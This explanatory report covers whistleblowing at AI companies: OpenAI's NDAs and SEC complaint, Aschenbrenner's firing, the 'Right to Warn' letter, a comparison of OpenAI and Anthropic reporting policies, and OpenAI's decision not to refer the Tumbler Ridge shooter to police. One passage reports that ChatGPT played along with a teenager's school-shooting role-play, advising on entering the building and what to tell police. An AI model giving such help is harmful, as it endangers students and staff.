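On July 1, 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. They asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from bringing concerns to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They had already filed a formal complaint.

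They alleged that OpenAI had required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and had made them waive the rewards that Congress created for whistleblowers. They also objected that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reports to the SEC, and that the agreements were confidential. The consent requirement is the most serious for a safety report, because an employee would have had to tell the company before telling the regulator, and the company could have refused.

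OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to raise issues with any national, federal, state or local agency. Transformer reported that the company also said it had never tried to bar such disclosures. Both sides could be describing real documents, since a contract can forbid disclosures that a staff policy permits, and employees who read both would still be unsure whether they could safely contact the SEC.

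### Aschenbrenner's account of his dismissal

Aschenbrenner belonged to OpenAI's superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. In April 2024 the news site The Information reported that OpenAI had fired him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner gave his account on June 4 in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*.

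In his telling, he wrote an internal memo in 2023 arguing that OpenAI's security was "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key research secrets. Colleagues and some leaders mostly called it helpful. After a major security incident a few weeks later, he sent the memo to a couple of board members. Days later, he learned that OpenAI's leaders were very unhappy with him, apparently because the directors had pressed them about security. Human resources gave him an official warning. He says the person delivering it called his worry about Chinese espionage racist and unconstructive.

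Aschenbrenner also said that a company lawyer met with him in 2024 and asked about his views on AI progress and security, and whether he and his team were loyal to the company. The lawyer also asked what he had been doing in November 2023, when the board removed Altman and most employees signed a letter that helped bring Altman back. Aschenbrenner had not signed it. By his account, OpenAI then searched his files and messages and fired him.

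The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about the safety and security measures OpenAI would need on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any mental work a person can. Aschenbrenner agrees he sent it to three outside researchers for feedback. He says people at OpenAI did this all the time, and that he had first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. When he asked which part was confidential, OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028. He answered that the company had publicly announced a four-year planning horizon for his team.

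He says OpenAI also made lesser accusations. One was that he had been unforthcoming about who received the document, which he attributes to forgetting a minor episode from more than six months earlier. Another was that he had told outsiders, including someone at a think tank, that he expected AGI to become a government project.

According to Aschenbrenner, OpenAI told him that his dismissal was "a firing and not a warning" because of the security memo. When Patel pressed him, he explained that he meant the warning he had previously received for sharing it. By his account, the memo was not the only cause, and OpenAI treated the later document as a second offence after he had taken the memo to the board.

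### OpenAI's account, and what remains unknown

OpenAI did not respond to Transformer's request for comment for *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. A month later it answered the *New York Times*, whose article also appeared in The Star as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). Spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the company appreciated the employee's concerns and that "this did not lead to his separation". She added that OpenAI disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

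This directly contradicts his account. If OpenAI punished him more harshly because he had written to the board, the memo contributed to his dismissal even if he also broke a confidentiality rule, which would meet OSHA's test of whether a report influenced the decision in any way. The memo made no difference if OpenAI would have fired anyone who shared such a document.

Accounts of the security incident also conflict. The *Times* reported that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details from employees' technical discussions. Executives told staff that April but did not inform the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known link to a foreign government. The *Times* presented this breach as the reason for Aschenbrenner's memo. But in a statement quoted by CryptoSlate, OpenAI said that it had dealt with the incident and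 told its board before he joined. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the incident happened after he had written a memo as an employee. Either he meant a different incident or one of the accounts has the order wrong.

Izmailov's dismissal could support either side. Nobody has reported that he wrote to the board, so his case might suggest that OpenAI was genuinely looking for leaks. But he had also worked on the superalignment team, and Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* noted it was unclear what either man had supposedly leaked.

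The memo, the written warning, the shared document and the notes of the final meeting could settle much of the dispute over Aschenbrenner's dismissal, but none of them is public. Nor are any records of how OpenAI treated other people who sent safety ideas to outsiders. Mowshowitz concluded that the leak was "at best a pretext" if Aschenbrenner's statements were true and complete, which has not been confirmed.

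Patel partly defended the company, saying that Aschenbrenner had gone outside the regular chain of command. He also thought it odd for human resources to treat the board as an adversary, since the directors were supposed to make sure that OpenAI followed its mission. Aschenbrenner conceded he had not always been diplomatic. He said it would have been reasonable for OpenAI to tell him that they disagreed and should part ways.

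He also turned down equity, worth close to $1 million, because he would not sign the exit agreement. Unlike Kokotajlo, he did not yet own the equity, because OpenAI fired him shortly before his first equity was due to vest. The offer was therefore closer to ordinary severance. He now runs a hedge fund, according to Fortune (2025), so the loss did not ruin him. An engineer with a family and a work visa might have found it harder to refuse the offer.

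### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and twelve others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on the day of Aschenbrenner's interview. Eleven of the thirteen had worked at OpenAI or still did, and all four of its current employees signed anonymously. They asked advanced AI companies to commit to four things:

- The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
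- It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
- It will support open criticism and let staff raise risks with the public as well as with those bodies, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The argument was mostly over the last request. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, objected that it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged necessary, and that leaks from leading AI companies could be dangerous. He also predicted that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they thought those colleagues might stop a launch or attack it afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing she might delay the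 release, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

Achiam's description is too broad, because the signatories accepted that people should first use an adequate anonymous process once one exists. A company could therefore avoid most public disclosures by building a good channel, and the threat of disclosure gives it a reason to do so. But the letter does not define "adequate" or name anyone to judge when a process has failed. In practice the employee would decide, which is what worried Achiam. Mowshowitz, who was sympathetic to the signatories, also thought this request went too far.

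Another signatory, Jacob Hilton, gave a more ordinary example. A team carrying out OpenAI's Preparedness Framework might have too little time to finish its tests. Its members could complain only to the company that had set the deadline, and confidentiality agreements would stop them from telling anyone else. In response to the letter, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but its statement did not address the four requests.

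### Congress asks, and OpenAI publishes its policy

Five senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to Altman on July 22, 2024. They asked him to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements and would give up other means of penalising critics, such as barring them from tender offers. They also asked whether OpenAI itself followed the practices it required of its suppliers, which included having whistleblower channels and strict rules against retaliation.

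Kwon replied on July 31 that OpenAI had introduced an anonymous hotline, the "Integrity Line", in March 2024, though OpenAI now dates it to April. The hotline existed before the Vox story, but only from about the time Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo left.

The next day Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and the number of times since 2023 that employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. That number would have helped show whether the disputed consent rule was used in practice.

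On August 8, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked OpenAI how many reports the hotline had received, how many had reached the board, what happened in each case, and whether the company had disciplined anyone who made a report. They also requested every version of the employee handbook since January 2022 and asked which document would prevail if the handbook conflicted with an employment agreement.

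OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. According to AIWI, it was the first leading AI developer to make such a policy public. OpenAI said it published the policy because it believes in rigorous debate about AI. The 2025 campaign statement *Call on AI companies* says OpenAI did so only after public pressure over the non-disparagement clauses. No public document confirms either explanation, but the timing fits the campaigners' account better, because OpenAI published the policy two months after members of Congress had asked to see its internal rules.

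Warren and Trahan wanted figures, but the campaigners found in 2025 that no major AI company, including OpenAI, published data on what happened to its employees' reports. The October 2024 policy listed AI safety concerns as violations of laws, regulations or company policies, so it would probably have excluded Kokotajlo's complaint that OpenAI was spending too little on safety.

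## The written reporting procedures of OpenAI and Anthropic

In its October 2024 policy, OpenAI told staff that concerns about strategic priorities, research plans or launches "should be referred to the appropriate teams", which meant the teams already in charge of those subjects. Under this policy, Kokotajlo's complaint about safety spending would probably have gone back to the people who had set that spending.

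On January 12, 2026, OpenAI replaced that three-page policy with a 13-page one that has a separate procedure for AI safety concerns. Anthropic had published a reporting policy in December 2025 and revised it in February 2026. OpenAI lets staff report almost any danger from its technology, but promises them little more than a check on how the company made its decision. Anthropic promises an investigation and regular updates to its board, but only for reports that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

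### Misconduct and safety concerns at OpenAI

OpenAI defines misconduct as conduct that breaks a law, regulation or company policy, or creates a workplace health and safety risk. Fraud, harassment and bypassing access controls count as misconduct. OpenAI's examples of AI safety concerns include unsafe model outputs, weak safeguards against known misuse, and gaps in red-teaming or launch processes.

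OpenAI investigates credible reports of misconduct. It checks for conflicts of interest and chooses a team, typically from compliance, employee relations or security. An investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy. The investigator then discusses the findings with HR and takes them to the appropriate manager, and they agree on the outcome and any discipline. In some cases, including retaliation complaints, OpenAI may contact the employee who made the report again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation to ask whether anyone has retaliated.

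OpenAI prefers staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary work discussions. If that fails, or they feel uncomfortable doing so, they can go to the Compliance team or use its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line. Compliance then consults subject matter experts and may conclude that the right people have made or are making the decision. Otherwise, it may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). OpenAI writes that this process is "not considered a formal investigation", because its purpose is to find out whether the right decision-makers had enough information.

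Such a review can end without anyone deciding whether the employee was right. If an executive reads an alarming test result, understands it and approves the launch anyway, Compliance can close the matter because the right person made an informed decision, even if it was a bad one.

The review is better suited to cases where bad news never reached the person making the decision, which may have happened with Shane Jones's reports to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. Kokotajlo had already spoken to the chief executive, Altman, so a review of his complaint would probably have found that Altman knew about it and disagreed.

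The same event can fall under either of OpenAI's procedures. OpenAI lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework as a safety concern, but counts an intentional violation of its AI safety policies as misconduct. An employee who notices a skipped test will often not know whether a colleague skipped it intentionally. OpenAI does not explain how it sorts a report that could be either.

### Which reports have a deadline

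OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and to give an update within 30 days, unless there are extenuating circumstances. Both deadlines appear only in the misconduct part of the policy. For a safety concern, OpenAI promises that Compliance will tell the employee when the review has ended, but sets no deadline.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists the deadlines as a major improvement directly after praising the new category for safety concerns, and does not mention that they apply only to misconduct. An engineer who reads this and reports a danger a week before a launch might therefore expect an answer within two days, which OpenAI has not promised.

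In practice, OpenAI may answer safety concerns as quickly as misconduct reports, since Compliance is responsible for tracking each concern and "helping ensure timely consideration". The new deadlines are still progress for people who report misconduct, because in November 2025 OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its policy had no specific timelines.

### Telling someone outside OpenAI

OpenAI also lists unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. An employee who reports a danger can therefore be reported for misconduct if they also disclose it to a third party without authorisation.

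Under the policy, staff may report to regulators, law enforcement or Congress without notifying OpenAI first, and OpenAI promises not to retaliate if they do so in good faith. This addresses the 2024 complaint to the SEC, which alleged that employees needed the company's consent to make such reports. OpenAI also names the California attorney general's hotline as a place to report potentially catastrophic safety issues.

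The list of authorities does not include journalists or outside researchers. Aschenbrenner sent his brainstorming document to three outside researchers, and under the 2026 wording OpenAI could call that misconduct if the document was confidential and he had no permission to share it. His defence was that colleagues did this all the time, which would still raise the question of whether OpenAI enforced the rule equally. OpenAI justifies the prohibition on revealing trade secrets by citing its technology's importance for US national security.

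Employees in the European Union have somewhat more freedom to disclose problems outside the company. In an appendix on EU law that has no equivalent for employees in San Francisco, OpenAI acknowledges that the law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society in limited circumstances. These include cases where the employee has already reported the problem and nobody acted in time, or where the employee reasonably believes the public is in imminent danger.

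Anonymous reporters can exchange messages with Compliance through the Integrity Line, and OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. OpenAI's 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to identify anonymous reporters. The main text of the 2026 version does not repeat this rule. The rule may matter most in a small team, where a detailed complaint about one test can reveal who wrote it, even without metadata.

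### Anthropic's policy and the RSP

Anthropic's policy is much narrower. According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), it covers only suspected noncompliance with the RSP. Anthropic said that other policies, which it had not published, dealt with lawbreaking and other misconduct. The channel seems to be open to research partners and outside evaluators as well as staff.

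Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool. In the December version, they went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the RSP. Jared Kaplan held that role at the time. Reports about the officer went to Anthropic's president.

Anthropic published the February revision on March 24, 2026. It said the revision added reporting channels and a way for employees to make informal inquiries about possible violations. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, requires that staff be able to choose who receives their report. The choices must include at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If a report concerns the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. By default, the officer still receives and handles reports.

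Anthropic commits to investigate each report promptly, correct the problem if it substantiates the report, and document its findings. The board gets quarterly updates on reports, whether substantiated or not. If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly and may also tell the public.

These commitments apply to reports, not informal conversations. The inquiry route is useful for employees who aren't sure what the RSP requires, but if an employee gets a reassuring answer and drops the matter, the concern may never appear in the board's quarterly update.

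According to its Transparency Hub, Anthropic also has an emergency system for incidents involving harmful uses of its services and a general forum where staff can suggest safety improvements. An employee who thinks a decision is dangerous but consistent with the RSP can use the forum, though the RSP does not commit Anthropic to investigating what people post there.

### How changing the RSP changes what staff can report

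Anthropic's reporting policy covers only breaches of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (RSP), so Anthropic can narrow what employees can report under it by changing only the RSP. The 2025 version of the RSP required specific safeguards for models above certain capability levels. If Anthropic could not put them in place immediately, it had to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. An employee who saw such a model running without the safeguards or adequate interim measures could report noncompliance.

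Anthropic rewrote the RSP in February 2026. The new version separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following unilaterally. For example, Anthropic recommends that the developer of a model able to automate AI research make a strong argument that the model will not help anyone cause a catastrophe. It commits to that standard only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. In other situations, an employee who thinks Anthropic lacks such an argument may be right about the danger but still have no noncompliance to report.

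Anthropic describes the goals for improving safeguards in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments". Missing a goal wouldn't violate its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), but hiding the miss would, because Anthropic has promised to disclose its failures.

Critics objected to the rewrite for broader reasons. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of complaints by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that Anthropic abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. The research organisation GovAI was more sympathetic in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On balance, it thought a company should be honest about its constraints rather than keep commitments it won't follow.

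GovAI's argument is reasonable as a judgement about honesty, but when a company honestly withdraws a firm commitment, employees who object have only a disagreement with management, not a definite breach to report. The Institute for Law & AI's objection to laws with this limit applies equally to a company that imposes the limit on itself.

The rewrite also created new obligations whose breach employees can report. Anthropic must now publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and must either keep to the safeguards it describes there or disclose noteworthy changes. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and Anthropic expects them to object if the public version leaves out too much. Staff may therefore find it easier to allege a breach of procedure than to claim that a model is too dangerous.

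The rules also change often. Anthropic issued five versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy between February 24 and July 8, 2026. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects some of the directors.

Anthropic has a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for complying with California's TFAIA. It covers hacking and harmful manipulation, which are not among the RSP's current capability thresholds. If an employee believes that Anthropic broke this framework, the published reporting policy may not apply, because breaking the framework does not necessarily breach the RSP.

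### The procedures compared

| | OpenAI, misconduct | OpenAI, AI safety concern | Anthropic, RSP noncompliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff can report | Breaches of law, regulation or company policy, and workplace dangers | Any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could cause harm | Possible breaches of the RSP |
| Who receives it | A manager, Compliance, HR, Legal, security investigators or the Integrity Line | Colleagues and managers first, then Compliance or the Integrity Line | The Responsible Scaling Officer or another executive; a board member if it concerns the officer |
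| Anonymous reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline | Acknowledgement in two business days, update in 30 days | None | "Promptly" |
| Who decides | The investigator on the facts, with a manager on the outcome | Compliance with experts, or the leaders it escalates to | The Responsible Scaling Officer by default |
| What reaches the board | Serious allegations may go to the Audit Committee | Some concerns may go to the SSC | Quarterly updates, and prompt notice of substantiated material risks |
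| Appeal | None described | None described | None described in the RSP |

Both companies forbid retaliation, but an employee may not be able to enforce that promise in court. AIWI warns that an internal policy creates enforceable rights only if the company explicitly says it does and does not revoke those rights in the employment contract. An OpenAI engineer who lost their job after using the Integrity Line would probably have to rely on a statute. AIWI also notes that OpenAI has not ruled out claiming attorney-client privilege over its discussions of a report, which could keep evidence from an employee who sues.

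In the "protected activity" section of its policy, Anthropic treats internal reports of RSP noncompliance as legally protected from retaliation. AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant and planned to ask.

Anthropic goes further than OpenAI on exit agreements. It commits in the RSP that no non-disparagement clause will stop a person from raising safety concerns or from revealing that the clause exists. Jeremy Schlatter's 2024 release from OpenAI did not give him the freedom to reveal such a clause. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it now uses non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where they are mutual.

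### An engineer who thinks red-teaming was too short

Suppose a team plans three weeks of red-teaming for a new model but stops after one because the launch date is close. An engineer thinks this is unsafe.

An OpenAI employee concerned about gaps in red-teaming would normally raise the problem first with the team or in a launch meeting. If that failed, she could go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line. OpenAI gives gaps in red-teaming as an example of a safety concern, so nobody should reject her report as out of scope. Compliance would then ask who approved the launch and what they knew.

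If the person who approved it thought the full three weeks of testing had taken place, Compliance has found a real failure and can take it to senior leaders or the SSC. If that person knew about the shorter test and considered it adequate, Compliance may conclude that the decision was properly made, without having to decide whether one week was enough. The policy doesn't pause the launch in the meantime, so the model could be public before she hears back.

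If she had reason to believe that someone knowingly skipped a test that company policy required, her report would instead be an allegation of misconduct, which comes with an investigator and deadlines. Having separate procedures gives her an incentive to accuse a colleague when she only wants two more weeks of testing. OpenAI protects her if she reasonably believes that misconduct may have occurred, but the accusation may still end her working relationship with the colleague.

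At Anthropic, she would first have to find a commitment in the RSP that the shortened test might have broken. The RSP does not set a fixed amount of red-teaming for each model, but Anthropic does commit to maintaining its protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons, and those protections include red-teaming. If the latest Risk Report had described three weeks of this red-teaming, and Anthropic neither ran the full three weeks nor disclosed the change, she would have a good argument that it had broken that commitment.

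If the missing tests were about a chatbot's advice to suicidal teenagers, Anthropic's RSP would not cover the employee's report, because it deals only with catastrophic risks. She would have to use the general forum or one of Anthropic's other policies. At OpenAI, she would follow the same procedure for these tests as for tests of catastrophic risks.

An Anthropic employee who suspects that a launch broke the company's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) could start with an informal inquiry about how Anthropic interprets the commitment in question. To get an investigation, she would need to submit a report, which could be anonymous. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant deployment decisions and also interprets the RSP, so the same person might have approved the launch and then have to judge whether it broke the policy. The employee could describe her report as one about the officer's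 conduct, which should bring in a board member.

Anthropic would have to investigate the report and record its findings. The board would hear about the report in a quarterly update even if the company rejected it, but that update might come almost three months after the launch. The board would hear sooner only if Anthropic had substantiated the report and found a material safety risk.

### Why the companies prefer ordinary discussion

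OpenAI argues that people need a lot of context to evaluate and resolve a safety concern. For example, whether one week of red-teaming is enough depends on how much the model differs from the previous one, what the testers found, and what other safeguards the product has. People in a launch meeting know this context, which a compliance officer usually lacks, and they can order more tests the same afternoon.

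A formal investigation can take weeks and treats a colleague's judgement as a possible offence. If every objection to a launch led to one, employees might argue less openly. In October 2026, while defending its dismissal of three safety researchers, OpenAI said that safety and research debates "happen every day" at the company and are often highly critical, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. Anthropic's open forum for safety suggestions also depends on employees speaking openly.

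The argument is convincing for most disagreements but weaker once discussion has failed, because the people with the most context are often the ones whose decision the employee disputes. OpenAI partly accepts this by offering Compliance as another route. But Compliance then relies on subject matter experts, and AIWI could not tell whether these would come from inside or outside the company.

Employees also have to trust a reporting procedure enough to use it. AIWI's *AI Companies*, its publication campaign page, reports that many current and former insiders interviewed did not know or understand their company's reporting system. One respondent to AIWI's anonymous survey said that using official channels would probably bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not say how many people it asked, so it is unclear how common this fear is.

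### AIWI's verdict on the two policies

AIWI had reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with outside experts and sent its recommendations to the company's leaders. In its preliminary assessment of the new version, AIWI found that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 it considered critical. OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when it received the feedback, so it is unclear how many changes resulted from AIWI's recommendations.

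The three most important improvements were a central role for Compliance, a separate category for AI safety concerns, and commitments to communicate with people who report. They help someone with a safety concern less, because the deadlines don't apply to them. Still, moving the work from Legal to Compliance partly answers the criticism that the lawyers who would defend the company were also receiving the complaints.

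AIWI found several remaining gaps in OpenAI's policy. OpenAI does not explain how independent Compliance is from Legal, HR and the executives. Employees who disagree with the outcome of a report have no way to appeal it or go directly to the SSC. Only the EU appendix requires the reporter's consent before OpenAI shares their identity beyond authorised staff. OpenAI does not commit to publishing figures on how well the system works. AIWI also noted that the policy leaves out several of the TFAIA's requirements, though the company may meet them in practice.

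The lack of a direct route to the board matters especially at OpenAI, where Aschenbrenner says he received a warning after writing to directors. OpenAI listed the board as a permitted recipient of reports in its answers to the Future of Life Institute, but neither the 2024 nor the 2026 version of its written procedures names the board as a reporting channel. Both versions present their lists of channels as examples.

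AIWI gave Anthropic credit for committing to monitor its reporting system and have it reviewed, which no other leading AI developer had publicly done. Anthropic had also shared some information about the system's use during a review with METR. AIWI said Anthropic was the first to publish its procedures without pressure from a regulator or a scandal. That description is generous, since California had already passed the TFAIA and AIWI's own campaign had been running for five months.

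AIWI advises employees of any of these companies to see an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. The National Whistleblower Center, an American nonprofit, tells insiders generally to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a company's legal department.

### What the other companies have published

AIWI started its campaign in July 2025 at an event on Capitol Hill. More than 30 organisations and experts backed it, including Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, according to wallstreet-online's *New Campaign Calls on AI Companies to Publish Their Whistleblowing Policies*. They asked AI companies to publish first their reporting policies and then evidence of how well these worked, such as the number of reports, the outcomes and the retaliation complaints.

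AIWI argues that publishing a reporting procedure would not hurt a company competitively because the procedure contains no trade secrets. It also cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies, 54 percent of which published statistics on their whistleblowing cases. The news site The Information reported that one AI company, which it did not name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

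According to AIWI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had still not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that several internal policies covered whistleblowing and that it also had a public policy, pointing to Google's code of conduct. AIWI does not count a general statement of this kind as publication, because outsiders can't use it to assess how the company handles a report.

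Google DeepMind's answers to the survey were the strongest on paper. It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches a final outcome within 90. If it misses these deadlines, employees may escalate both internally and to regulators. Outsiders can't check any of this while the internal policies stay private. AIWI also cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' reporting systems in the Netherlands that ranked Google among the bottom three.

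xAI's answers changed a lot within a few months. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 01* (2025), from July, xAI said it did not allow anonymous reports and needed management's approval before investigating one. By November it said that it allowed anonymous reports and that its investigators could start work independently. But xAI also reported a narrower scope. In July it had said its policy covered credible safety concerns and pressure to compromise safety standards, and in November it selected only violations of laws and regulations. With no published policy, outsiders can't tell whether xAI changed its rules or just its answers.

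Outsiders can compare OpenAI's survey answers with its published policy. In November 2025, OpenAI said that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule had been broken. The 2024 policy, which was still in force, only referred complaints about lawful launch decisions to the responsible teams. OpenAI could argue that this counts as coverage, but an employee who relied on the survey would have expected more.

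Anthropic told the institute that its policy covered every kind of concern on the list, including misleading statements about AI capabilities. The policy it published a month later covers only the RSP, so documents that remain private presumably cover the other concerns. Four companies answered a question about protections against retaliation, and none said that its policy specified a remedy, such as compensation or reinstatement, for an employee who suffers it.

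Meta and Microsoft do not appear in the November survey. AIWI credits Meta only with disclosing that it has a policy and does not rate Microsoft. Jones's letters and the "Report It Now" reply he released are among the few public descriptions of how Microsoft handles an employee's report about AI.

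## OpenAI and Meta: staff warnings that leaders considered and rejected

Shane Jones struggled to find anyone at Microsoft who would decide what to do about his report. At Meta in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025, staff warnings did reach people with the power to act, who rejected much of what the staff wanted. The argument at Meta was over romantic and sexual conversations between chatbots and minors. OpenAI's staff disagreed about whether to report a ChatGPT user to the police.

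### The account OpenAI banned but did not report

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself.

OpenAI's automated systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, after she spent several days describing violent scenarios with guns. About a dozen employees examined the messages, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which summarises reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. Some doubted that the case met the legal and internal standards for a referral. Others saw a possible real threat and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, urged senior management to contact the Canadian police, but OpenAI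 decided against it. The company banned the account in June 2025.

OpenAI would refer a user to the police only if the activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". In a statement reported in CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), it said it did not refer people more readily because police arriving unannounced at someone's home can be distressing and referrals raise privacy concerns. OpenAI said it had found no credible or imminent planning in the shooter's account.

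OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, since an attack eight months away was arguably not imminent in June. But a rule that requires imminence will miss people who take a long time to act, and some of OpenAI's staff were already arguing that the company referred too few cases.

She evaded the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police had named her, according to Castanet's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account*.

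### Who said no

Accounts differ on who made the decision. Fortune's *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town OpenAI failed to alert police* (2026) describes a dozen staff who debated whether to alert the authorities and "ultimately decided not to", which suggests that the group made the decision. In The Decoder's account, management turned down a request from some of the group's members.

British Columbia makes a stronger claim in its September 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman, alleging that members of the safety team recommended contacting the police and that Altman and other leaders overruled them. The province bases this allegation on OpenAI whistleblowers who spoke to the *Journal*, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026). Plaintiffs in the related cases say that two employees who reviewed the account considered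 the threat credible.

No internal record of the decision is public, so Altman's personal role in it remains an allegation. He apologised to the town in April 2026 for not alerting the police, but his apology as chief executive does not establish that he made the decision himself.

### The argument over the threshold

Later that summer, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met to discuss about ten cases and settle the criteria for referrals. OpenAI was then referring roughly 15 to 30 cases a year. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, which draws on a later *Journal* investigation, reports that the investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed internally.

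In one of the cases, OpenAI contacted the police about a high-school student in Tennessee who appeared to be planning a school shooting with ChatGPT's help. It did not contact them about a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates. He had uploaded a map of his school, pictures of himself with a gun, and photos of the cheerleaders he wanted to imagine killing. As far as employees know, he has not committed any violence since.

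The Texas teenager's later behaviour is weak evidence of whether the decision in that case was right. When no attack follows, a company that didn't refer someone to the police may have judged correctly or been lucky, while a police visit may have prevented an attack or frightened a harmless teenager. Companies will therefore have very little reliable data for checking their referral thresholds against outcomes.

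The Texas chats also revealed a problem with ChatGPT's responses. The model had reportedly played along for hours, advising the user on where to enter the building and what to say to the police. OpenAI could have fixed the responses without calling anyone or settling the question of the user's privacy, on which investigators and lawyers could reasonably disagree.

### What happens when the threshold moves

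Suppose a company's systems flag 10,000 accounts in a year, and ten of the users will attack someone if nobody intervenes. Reviewers can't identify those ten with certainty, so they must choose how worrying an account has to look before they refer it. The numbers below are invented, though the strict threshold produces about as many referrals as OpenAI made in 2025.

| Threshold | Accounts referred | Real threats referred | Real threats missed | False referrals |
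|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 24 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| Middle | 207 | 7 | 3 | 200 |
| Loose | 1,008 | 9 | 1 | 999 |

Moving from the strict option to the middle one catches three more threats and adds 180 false referrals, or 60 for each extra threat. Moving from the middle option to the loose one catches two more threats and adds 799 false referrals, or about 400 for each. The second move adds more false referrals per threat because the company has already referred the most obvious cases.

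A referral doesn't always prevent an attack, either. Let *p* be the chance that a particular user will attack, *s* the chance that a warning to the police stops the attack, *M* the harm of an attack and *F* the harm of a false referral. Referring the account does more good than harm, on average, when

*p* × *s* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*.

If an attack is as bad as 1,000 false referrals and the police stop a quarter of the attacks they hear about, the company should refer anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.4 percent. About 1.6 percent of the accounts added by moving from the strict threshold to the middle one are real threats, compared with only about 0.25 percent of those added by moving from middle to loose, so the company should use the middle threshold. But if the police could stop half of these attacks, the cutoff would fall to about 0.2 percent and the company should use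 the loose threshold.

Even the best threshold in the table would refer mostly harmless people. An executive may therefore be right that nearly everyone the investigators want to refer is harmless, but still be wrong to oppose the policy. The investigators can't justify a lower threshold just by citing a case that the strict one missed, because every threshold in the table misses someone.

The values of *s* and *F* are the hardest to estimate. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s ban of Canada school shooter’s account raises scrutiny* reports that police knew about Van Rootselaar's mental health problems and had already removed guns from her home, then later returned them. Another warning might have changed little, but the police could have combined OpenAI's information with what they already knew, which reviewers reading chats normally can't do. An ambiguous chat is more concerning when officers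 have already removed guns from the user's home.

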